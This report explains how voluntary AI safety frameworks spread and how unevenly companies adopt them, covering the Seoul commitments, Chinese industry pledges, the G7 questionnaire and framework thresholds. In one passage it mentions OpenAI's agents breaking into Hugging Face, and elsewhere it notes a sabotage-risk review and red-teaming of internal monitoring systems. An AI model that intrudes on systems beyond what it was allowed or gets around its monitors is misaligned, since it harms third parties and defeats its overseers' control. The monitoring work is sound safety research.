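# Voluntary AI safety frameworks without central verification: how they spread, how unevenly they are adopted, and how they compare with voluntary schemes in other industries

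## What voluntary safety frameworks are and why companies join them

A voluntary scheme is any code, pledge, framework or standard that a company may join or leave without breaking the law. Companies use such schemes to show that they do more for safety or the environment than the law requires. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, traces the first programmes to Japan in the 1950s and their worldwide rise to the 1990s. By 2010 the most popular, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, covered 250,000 facilities in 155 countries.

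AI companies began making voluntary safety commitments in 2023. Since then they have written their own safety policies and signed pledges proposed by governments and others, but no central body checks whether they comply. Other industries have used unchecked or partly checked commitments for much longer, and most of the theory about when such commitments work comes from studying those industries.

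### Four kinds of scheme

People use "voluntary framework" for documents that differ a good deal in who writes them, who checks them and what happens to a company that breaks them.

A pledge is a short public promise that companies sign, usually at the invitation of a government or some other host. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Another firm's briefing, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would face bad press and the White House's displeasure. The Ditchley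 Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted a similar pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed by early December 2026, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

A trade association writes an industry code for its members and often makes it a condition of membership. The association checks compliance or lets members report on themselves, and its last resort is to expel a member. Jennifer Nash, writing in a National Academies Press volume, points out that policing members may drive them away, since a company can benefit from the association's lobbying without belonging to it. She finds codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves, such as chemicals, whose code is Responsible Care. Penalties short of expulsion are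 also difficult to impose. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, a working paper by Lenox (2003), explains that fines and collective boycotts invite trouble under antitrust law, and that a company facing a penalty can leave the association.

A company can also write its own framework. In a frontier safety framework, an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The framework usually sets thresholds, which are levels of model capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It may also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot bring its risks below a stated level. The company runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls every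 component of this arrangement self-referential and notes that no institution can force a laboratory to delay or withdraw a model for breaching its commitments. That changes only if a law attaches duties to the framework.

One organisation writes a certifiable standard and others use it. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, adopts a standard only when two-thirds of the members who helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members approve. A facility must then pass an outside audit before it can receive a certificate and advertise it.

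Several schemes may cover the same subject with different members, terms or thresholds, which is called fragmentation. In fishing, the Swedish government backed a national label over the international Marine Stewardship Council's because it disliked a private body taking over a regulator's job. AI pledges have also begun to accumulate. Within about ten weeks in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed both the Accord and the Dumfries House Principles, while Microsoft signed the Principles but was not one of the Accord's six signatories.

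### Signing, doing and checking

Adoption means signing a pledge, publishing a framework or obtaining a certificate, while implementation means doing what the adopted text says. Sixteen companies adopted the voluntary commitments that the White House arranged in 2023, but they implemented them to different degrees. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' conduct and found that early signatories tended to do better than later ones.

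Someone has to check how much work a company does, and it matters a great deal who. Under self-reporting, the company describes its own conduct, as chemical firms did during the first decade of Responsible Care. A third-party audit is a check by an outside organisation, which the audited company often chooses and pays. The Accord takes this second approach. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

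Central verification is stricter. One body, which the members neither choose nor control, checks all of them against the same criteria. For example, a city health department inspects every restaurant in town using the same checklist. Restaurants cannot choose a more lenient inspector, and diners can compare their scores.

When each company arranges its own outside checks, readers can't compare the results across companies, even if the checkers are good. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four research organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and another, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. They may both find something important, but their work wouldn't let a reader rank OpenAI against Google.

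*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent party check whether AI companies follow their frameworks, since outsiders often cannot tell. It treats whether a framework is adequate as a separate question, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review.

The AI industry could in principle create the independent verifier that voluntary frameworks lack. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current AI self-regulation as a system in which participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The paper considers several technical methods of proving good conduct unworkable under those conditions, because a certificate means little unless a trusted outsider vouches for it. It adds that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors would be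 a different case, and it does not claim that companies are incapable of creating one.

### Why schemes spread with nobody in charge

A quarter of a million facilities adopted ISO 14001 without any authority ordering them to, and frontier safety frameworks likewise spread from one company to many before any law required them. The standard sociological explanation comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983), which argues that organisations in the same field become alike because of three pressures: coercion, imitation and professional norms.

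Coercion can come from anyone with power over the organisation, most obviously the state, but also customers. The American car industry requires its suppliers, and their suppliers, to adopt ISO 14001, so a parts maker that wants the business has little choice, even though the standard is legally voluntary. Political pressure can work on AI companies in the same way. OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it linked the arrangement to its promises under the Accord.

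When managers do not know what the right practice is, they copy organisations that look successful. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a survey of four decades of research on this subject, cites a study of a leading bank that copied highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. An AI company that has to plan for a danger nobody has yet encountered faces similar uncertainty, and a rival's published framework gives it a starting point.

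Professional norms spread when engineers, accountants or safety researchers who trained together take a shared view of proper practice from employer to employer. In real cases, the three pressures are hard to distinguish. A company that publishes a framework after its rivals have done so, on the advice of newly hired safety staff and shortly before a government summit, may be responding to all three.

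The evidence is better on how practices spread than on what follows when they do. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that most studies assume organisations in a field grow alike, and that few test this. The results of those that do depend on what they measure. One study of British public bodies found them very similar when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less so when it measured whether they had converged on a common practice. Another found that American colleges' programmes became more varied as the field matured. The three pressures therefore explain fairly well why safety frameworks spread, but they are a much weaker basis for expecting companies to act on them.

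Companies also join to forestall regulation. Lenox recounts that the American chemical industry's trade association was open about this motive, arguing that firms could cut pollution more cheaply by regulating themselves than under government rules. Voters and legislators are less inclined to want a law if they believe an industry has a problem under control. Governments can also use voluntary schemes to avoid regulating. Potoski and Prakash give the example of George W. Bush's administration, which set up voluntary climate programmes in place of mandatory rules. The Accord has a similar setting, since the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal AI legislation and preferred what the president called "tremendous self-policing".

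Avoiding regulation cannot be the only motive for setting up voluntary schemes, because environmental campaigners, who have no wish to spare companies from regulation, set them up too. Potoski and Prakash warn against judging a scheme by its origins, because one that began as a way to avoid a law may become serious. A scheme may also need the threat of law to hold together. Lenox describes a model in which companies keep taking part, despite the temptation to let others do the work, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow if the scheme collapsed.

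### Clubs that sell a reputation

Potoski and Prakash explain why companies join voluntary programmes by treating the programmes as clubs. Some companies would spend money to behave better if customers, investors and regulators rewarded them for it. Some customers, investors and regulators would gladly do so, but the market fails because they cannot see how companies operate and so cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. A voluntary programme offers a way around this problem by giving its members a badge that distinguishes them from other companies.

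The badge is what economists call a club good. Non-members cannot use it, and one member's use leaves just as much for the others, as with an uncrowded golf course. Members pay for it mainly by meeting the programme's obligations, and fees are a minor part of the cost. A company could do the same good works alone and announce them, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it, and the company could change its mind. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier study by Potoski and Prakash, attributes the appeal of joining to the club's established brand, which a company acting alone lacks. On this reasoning, a frontier safety framework is at best a weak club, because each company writes its own rules and the public has no common badge to show that a member has met a common standard.

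A club's sponsor has to decide how much to ask of members and how to catch those who cheat. Strict rules make membership more valuable but discourage companies from joining. A larger membership makes the club better known, but if every company belongs, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against cheating: outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. They also warn that because reputations change slowly, the sponsor of a respected programme can quietly weaken its rules and still benefit from its old reputation for a while. The International Organization for Standardization's voting rules make this difficult, whereas an AI company can revise its own framework whenever it likes.

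One well-known problem with voluntary schemes is free-riding, where a firm enjoys the reputation or safety that others' efforts produce without contributing. When the public cannot tell the firms in an industry apart, an accident at one hurts them all, and one firm's spending on safety improves the reputation of all, so each would prefer the others to spend the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this to AI. It argues that purely self-interested companies will take too little care, because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry while that developer would bear only part of the damage. The paper proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer acting as the central body for industry self-regulation. This could provide the central verification that voluntary frameworks lack, but participation would no longer be voluntary.

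Adverse selection is the tendency of an unchecked scheme to attract worse performers, who gain most from its reputation. Lenox compares membership to insurance. A company that has followed its industry's code can argue in court that it was not negligent, and this defense is most valuable to the companies most likely to be sued. Unless someone screens applicants, dirtier firms therefore have more reason to join. Lenox and a colleague reported this pattern in Responsible Care. Members may also relax their efforts after joining, as insured drivers might. A scheme that attracts poor performers can still succeed if joining improves them. Potoski and Prakash cite an Indian rating scheme for pulp and paper mills that reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants but not at the cleanest.

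Symbolic adoption, which organisation scholars call decoupling, is adoption without implementation. An organisation changes its formal structure but carries on as before when outsiders expect something that would interfere with its work, or when different outsiders expect incompatible things. This works only while people take the organisation on trust, so, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson observe, an organisation that decouples has a strong incentive to avoid close inspection or to control how it happens. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that rising regulatory pressure on AI will produce more ethics committees, audit procedures and responsible-AI roles without a matching gain in control over what companies deploy, but this is a proposition that does not yet have evidence behind it.

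A company may fail to follow a framework it has signed without acting in bad faith. Small firms in particular may sign because a customer insists, then lack the staff or knowledge to follow through. Auditing such a firm will expose the failure but won't make the firm more capable, and it may need training more than punishment.

### A worked example of joining and complying

An invented example shows how these forces conflict. Firms A and B can each stay out of a scheme, join and comply, or join and ignore the rules. Suppose staying out is worth nothing and joining brings a reputation worth $4 million. Complying costs A only $1 million, because it is already careful, but costs B $9 million. A member that outsiders expose as non-compliant loses $20 million, so the expected cost of cheating is $20 million multiplied by the chance of exposure.

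| Chance of exposure | Value of membership | A joins and complies | B joins and complies | Either joins and cheats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 9 = −5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Both join, only A complies |
| 50% | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 9 = −5 | 4 − 10 = −6 | A complies, B stays out |
| 50% | 12 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 12 − 10 = 2 | Both join and comply |

If cheating has a 10% chance of being exposed, A earns 3 by complying and would earn 2 by cheating, so it complies. B earns 2 by cheating, more than it would earn by complying or staying out, so it joins as a symbolic adopter and the scheme has full membership.

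If the chance of exposure rises to 50%, cheating costs 10 on average and B's best choice is to leave. Membership halves, but the amount of safety work doesn't change, because A was already doing all of it. The benefit is that outsiders can now believe the badge.

More checking would not bring B back. Complying costs 9, so while membership is worth only 4, B cheats if the chance of exposure is below 20% and leaves if it is higher. Raising the value of membership alone would not make B comply either. If membership is worth 12 but the chance of exposure stays at 10%, B gains 10 by cheating and 3 by complying. B complies only when membership is worth more than 9 and the chance of exposure is above 45%, as in the last row of the table. More checking can therefore reduce the number of members unless it also makes membership worth more.

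Credible checks might well make membership more valuable, because a buyer who suspects that half the members are cheating will give the badge little weight. But this works only if buyers care about what membership represents. Potoski and Prakash describe an experiment in which labelling clothes as made by a member of a programme to reduce water pollution made women more likely to buy them, but had no effect on men or on anyone shopping in outlet stores. Where buyers offer no reward, penalties on outsiders can replace it. If staying out cost B more than 5, say because a large customer refused to deal with non-members, then B would join and comply at 50% even with membership worth only 4. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* draws a similar conclusion from studies of real programmes, finding that the effective ones have both campaigners or a threatened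 law to discipline members and clear, impartial checks on compliance.

The example assumes that B cannot change the rules, but a company with its own framework can. Suppose B rewrites its promises so that keeping them costs 3 instead of 9. With membership worth 4 and a 50% chance of exposure, complying now earns B 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than leaving and far better than cheating. B stays in and keeps all its rewritten promises, and an auditor who checks only for compliance will pass it.

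## How AI safety frameworks spread from one company to many

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea was new that year, and METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it was the one to introduce it. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and offers to help companies write such policies.

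OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, an archived copy of METR's index of company policies. For eight months, only a handful of leading laboratories had such frameworks, and no international pledge set a deadline for adopting one until May 2024.

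### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, from China. The law firm Freshfields, in its briefing *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), considered it particularly significant that Chinese and American companies had signed the same text, although only one Chinese company, a start-up, had signed.

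The promise with a date attached was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France was to host. That gave the companies a little under nine months. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, goes on to set out eight numbered commitments, and the first five say what a company must do about risk:

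- Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to them.
- Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding its weights, the files that contain what the model has learned.
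- Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- Keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The remaining three concern accountability. A company must assign staff and resources to the work, tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats, and ways for users to tell whether AI made a picture or recording.

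The pause commitment from sixteen companies is strong on paper, but each company chooses its own thresholds and so decides when the pause would apply. Companies are expected to seek "input from trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. They may also withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

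The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This leaves another gap, because a signatory some way behind the leaders could argue that it has no such model and so doesn't need a framework.

The commitments assign nobody to check whether companies comply. The governments that announced them did not give themselves the power to inspect companies, and the text names no auditor, secretariat or complaints procedure. The closest provision is the last commitment, under which companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could meet it by explaining that no outsider does.

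The British government already had reason to doubt that promises would be enough. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were sufficient and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

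On the summit's final day, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the French summit. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders judge every company by the same standard, but the frameworks that companies later published used their own thresholds.

### The rush to publish before Paris

METR had three company policies to compare in its first analysis, in August 2024. By March 2025 it had twelve, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*. The Paris summit took place between those dates, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February. Google DeepMind already had a framework, so it had no deadline to meet, but it issued a second version that month.

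Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments on 7 February, bringing the total to twenty. They were the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The UK government's web page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no further change by June 2026.

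In December 2025, METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed twelve signatories that had published frameworks and six that had not. Of the other two, IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Adoption was also uneven across the countries where the companies are headquartered.

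| Headquarters | Signed | Published a framework | Published something else | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | – | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | – | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | – | – |
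| France | 1 | – | – | Mistral |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Ten of the original sixteen companies kept their promise to publish a framework, which is the easiest promise to check. Of the four that joined later, Nvidia and Magic published frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.AI did not. The companies that published nothing have apparently faced no penalty within the scheme. The official page, unchanged since February 2025, still lists them alongside the companies that published.

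The spread to new companies then stopped. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in its update of 9 December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a campaigning non-profit and a panel of experts grade nine AI developers, covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework, more than a year after the deadline and two years after signing.

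Companies that already had frameworks have been rewriting them more and more often. METR's *Published company policies*, a later edition of the index, lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and the end of 2025, and four more between February and May 2026. Meta has moved to a second, fuller document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. To know what a company has promised, a reader therefore has to check which version is in force.

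### Deadlines, templates and copying

Three pressures make organisations alike (coercion, imitation and professional norms), and coercion best explains when companies published their frameworks. The coercion was mild. No government could fine a company for arriving in Paris without a framework, but the company risked embarrassment in front of the governments that regulate it and buy from it. Even so, the number of frameworks quadrupled in the seven months that included the deadline and did not change in the nine months after it. If companies had published mainly because they were convinced of the idea, at least a few of the stragglers would probably have followed later in 2025.

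Laws have since replaced summits as the source of this pressure. The Future of Life Institute links the framework updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe. Alongside its voluntary policy, Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that refers to California's transparency law and the EU's AI Act.

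Companies facing a deadline to publish a framework could get help from specialists on what to write. METR published a comparison of the first three policies six months before the Paris summit, so a company starting from nothing could see what they had in common. METR now lists nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development, and a procedure for updating the policy. It has also written two example frameworks, one for companies not yet at the frontier, and presents both as illustrations, not recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has published a brief on the components of a framework.

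Professional norms usually spread in these ways. METR's staff also work inside the companies on the risks the frameworks cover. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and described how a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. So the same small group of people has proposed the idea of a framework, catalogued the examples and examined some of the work that frameworks call for.

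The similarities between the frameworks may not come from the templates, however. All twelve frameworks contain deployment safeguards, accountability arrangements and a procedure for updates, but the Seoul commitments include much the same things. A company that had read only the commitments it signed would have covered a good part of METR's list. METR's idea also predates the Seoul commitments and closely resembles them, so the similarities cannot show which of the two a given company was following.

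The evidence of imitation is clearer, at least in the vocabulary. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon later called its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical", and Microsoft and Meta use the same two words at the top of their own scales. OpenAI's first framework appeared only three months after Anthropic's, before any summit had asked for one, which also suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. But the companies might have reached the same ideas independently or after talking to the same advisers.

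Companies mostly copied the outline of one another's frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Those practices were public, and the median would be much closer to 54% if companies had copied the strongest parts of one another's frameworks. Companies that published later could satisfy the Seoul deadline with a document of the right type, and a few published documents that fit the type only loosely. Cohere's framework, for instance, deals largely with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and much less with catastrophe.

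### China's parallel commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think their absence was necessarily due to a lack of interest. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen companies signed a Chinese text instead, the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

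The signatories include most of the best-known names in Chinese AI. The list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) includes Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. It also includes the model developers DeepSeek ("DeepQuest" in the English version), Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and older AI specialists such as SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm. The remaining signatories are the security company 360 and two state telecoms groups, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom.

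The companies made six commitments. Each company will appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and build a team to assess risks. It will have experts attack its models before releasing or updating them. It will protect training data and customers' data, and test the security of the hardware and software its systems run on. It will also disclose its safety measures and its models' limitations, and research newer risks, including those from AI agents and robots.

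Singer finds that the Chinese text's wording is close enough to Seoul's to suggest direct inspiration, and in places is identical. In both, companies promise red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and an internal structure for managing risk. The Chinese text is more detailed on data and infrastructure, and includes a line on open-source releases, an area in which Chinese developers are especially strong.

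The Chinese text, however, lacks the core of the Seoul commitments. Companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not thresholds at which they would have to stop, and they do not commit to pausing. Singer argues that red lines could look too restrictive while the Chinese government wants to signal support for AI as a source of growth. The text also does not require companies to publish a framework and sets no deadline, which makes it harder to break. Anyone can see that Mistral has not published what it promised at Seoul, but an outsider would struggle to show that a Chinese company's baselines were unrealistic.

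The Chinese text has a stronger link to the state. The think tank that announced it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is under the industry ministry, which also guides the Alliance. In 2019 and 2020, Alliance working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge that, according to Singer, became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an Alliance pledge may reasonably see it as an early draft of the law. If the threat of a law holds members of a voluntary scheme together, as one account suggests, this should make the Chinese commitments more effective than their soft wording implies, but nobody has shown that it does.

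CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions, issued a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps most of the earlier text but adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess how people might misuse frontier systems in high-risk settings. CAICT announced at the same time that it would work with the signatories to implement the commitments through company disclosure and testing. If CAICT tested all the signatories against the same criteria, this would come closer to central verification than any arrangement under the Seoul commitments. However, CAICT runs the Alliance's secretariat, so it would be checking the Alliance's own members.

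Sources disagree about whether the disclosures have happened. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, write that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round, and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader commenting below the article calls it highly misleading. The reader says that the July text is a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were implementing the original commitments.

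The text published in July partly supports the comment's first point, because it is written in the name of the network's members and doesn't list companies. DeepSeek's absence may therefore mean little. The only evidence for the second point is an anonymous reader's word and a link to CAICT's website. Even if that point is right, the companies would have been describing their own conduct, much as American chemical firms did in the early years of Responsible Care. Nor would it change the fact that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had each promised a framework under the Seoul commitments and had not published one by the end of 2025.

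The nearest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework came from an organisation that had signed neither pledge. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and tests, based on it, of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran the tests with software from the British government's AI institute. Elmgren and colleagues see this as good practice spreading through local institutions without an overarching agreement. Organisations can adopt a framework without signing a pledge, and signing does not guarantee that they will adopt one.

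The Alliance has continued to produce pledges. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter, reports that thirteen Chinese companies signed another set of commitments in early February 2026, this time on the safety of AI agents.

### The G7 questionnaire

A third scheme asks companies to report on their work but not to make promises. The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and added a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Participating companies fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas of their work, including risk assessment, security, transparency and incident handling. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes every answer in full on its website.

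The Future of Life Institute describes this as the first globally standardised way for AI developers to disclose their safety practices in comparable detail. It makes companies easier to compare than the Seoul commitments do, because under those each company writes a document in its own format and readers have to work out which parts correspond. Readers can also see when a company has only half answered a question that its rivals answered properly.

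The common headings make the companies' answers easier to compare but no more reliable, since the companies are still reporting on themselves. Of the nine developers in the Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filled in the questionnaire, so it can't be used to compare the other six.

### Who joined what

The next table brings the schemes together. Most of it comes from the Institute's index, with evidence up to June 2026. The column on China's commitments comes from the Alliance's list of the first signatories. The EU Code is the European Union's non-binding code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, so it falls between a voluntary scheme and a legal duty.

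| Company | Seoul commitments | Own framework | China's commitments | G7 report | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | – | Submitted | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | – | Submitted | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | – | Submitted | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Published | – | None | Declined |
| xAI | Signed | Published | – | None | Safety and security chapter only |
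| Mistral | Signed | None | – | None | Signed |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | Signed | None (outside the G7) | No public stance |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | Signed | None (outside the G7) | No public stance |
| Alibaba | Not signed | None | Signed | None (outside the G7) | No public stance |

No single text has been signed by all nine companies, though each has signed at least one. The Seoul text comes closest, with seven. This fragmentation makes it harder to compare companies' conduct. Anthropic and DeepSeek, for example, have no shared promise to which both could be held.

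The companies in the table differ mostly by region. The five American-owned companies all signed at Seoul and published a framework. The three Chinese companies all joined the domestic scheme and have no framework, whether or not they promised one. They sent no report to the OECD because China is outside the G7, but that doesn't explain why Z.ai has no framework. Chinese law does require developers to remove illegal content, correct their models and report such incidents to the authorities, although the Institute points out that these rules don't directly address catastrophic risks.

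Although Mistral signed at both Seoul and Brussels and has its headquarters in a G7 country, it has neither published a framework nor sent a report. One company is too few to support a conclusion about Europe, but in Mistral's case the most developed AI law in the world had not led to a framework by June 2026.

A company's closeness to the frontier also affects which schemes it joins, but its home government and existing commitments seem to be better predictors. The three companies that had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit are also the only three that both submitted G7 reports and signed the whole EU Code. Joining took them less work because they had already done much of what was required. But Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks without being among the leaders, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Singer placed close to the best in the world in January 2025, did not.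 Meta and xAI had the money and staff to join every scheme but joined only some.

The column on frameworks shows only whether a document exists. The Future of Life Institute also rates how far each company has put its framework into practice. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented" and listed the extent of Meta's implementation as unclear. The 2026 edition rated Meta's framework substantially implemented and xAI's in progress.

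Part of the reason may be which companies answered the Institute's survey. xAI's 2025 rating relied on its survey response, but xAI did not respond in 2026. Meta did respond that year. Either company may also have changed its practices in those months, but the Institute had no inspectors at either one to check.

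## What the published AI frameworks promise and how far they differ

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all cover biological weapons in their frameworks, so this risk is a good test of how far the frameworks differ. The worry is that a model could help someone without specialist training make a known pathogen, or help an expert team make a worse one. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared the five frameworks as they stood in early June 2026. The next table draws on that comparison for four of the companies.

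| Company | Threshold | Safeguard | Who decides | What can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with making known weapons; help with making new ones | "ASL-3" protections for known weapons; for new ones, protections at least as strong over more kinds of use | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Their decision; no automatic pause |
| OpenAI | "High": more risk of severe harm by existing routes; "Critical": by new routes | Security controls and safeguards against misuse from High upwards | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A halt to development at Critical |
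| Google DeepMind | One level for "significant" harm, another for "severe" harm | Security at level "SL2+"; a written safety case at the severe level | The "appropriate governance function" | No outside release until that body accepts the remaining risk |
| Meta | "High" and "Critical", by how much a model contributes to a catastrophe | May include trained refusals and filters | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Either officer can withhold approval for release |

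The thresholds look similar but differ when applied. A model that can talk a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen would cross Anthropic's first threshold, because the weapon is not new. OpenAI would probably class the model as High, because the route to harm already exists. Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the harm was severe or only significant, terms it does not define in detail.

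Meta discloses no benchmark or pass mark for chemical and biological risks, so nobody outside the company could predict the result of its assessment. It promises only a mixture of automated tests, red-teaming and studies with human participants. Meta may have a good reason to withhold the details, since a published test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. It discloses more about cyberattacks, where a model's score on simple hacking challenges determines whether Meta gives it harder ones.

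The companies also set different thresholds for harm. xAI's is a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework, written with regulators in mind, sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for far worse events, such as threats to humanity's existence. None of the three companies attaches a numerical probability to its thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event would be acceptable.

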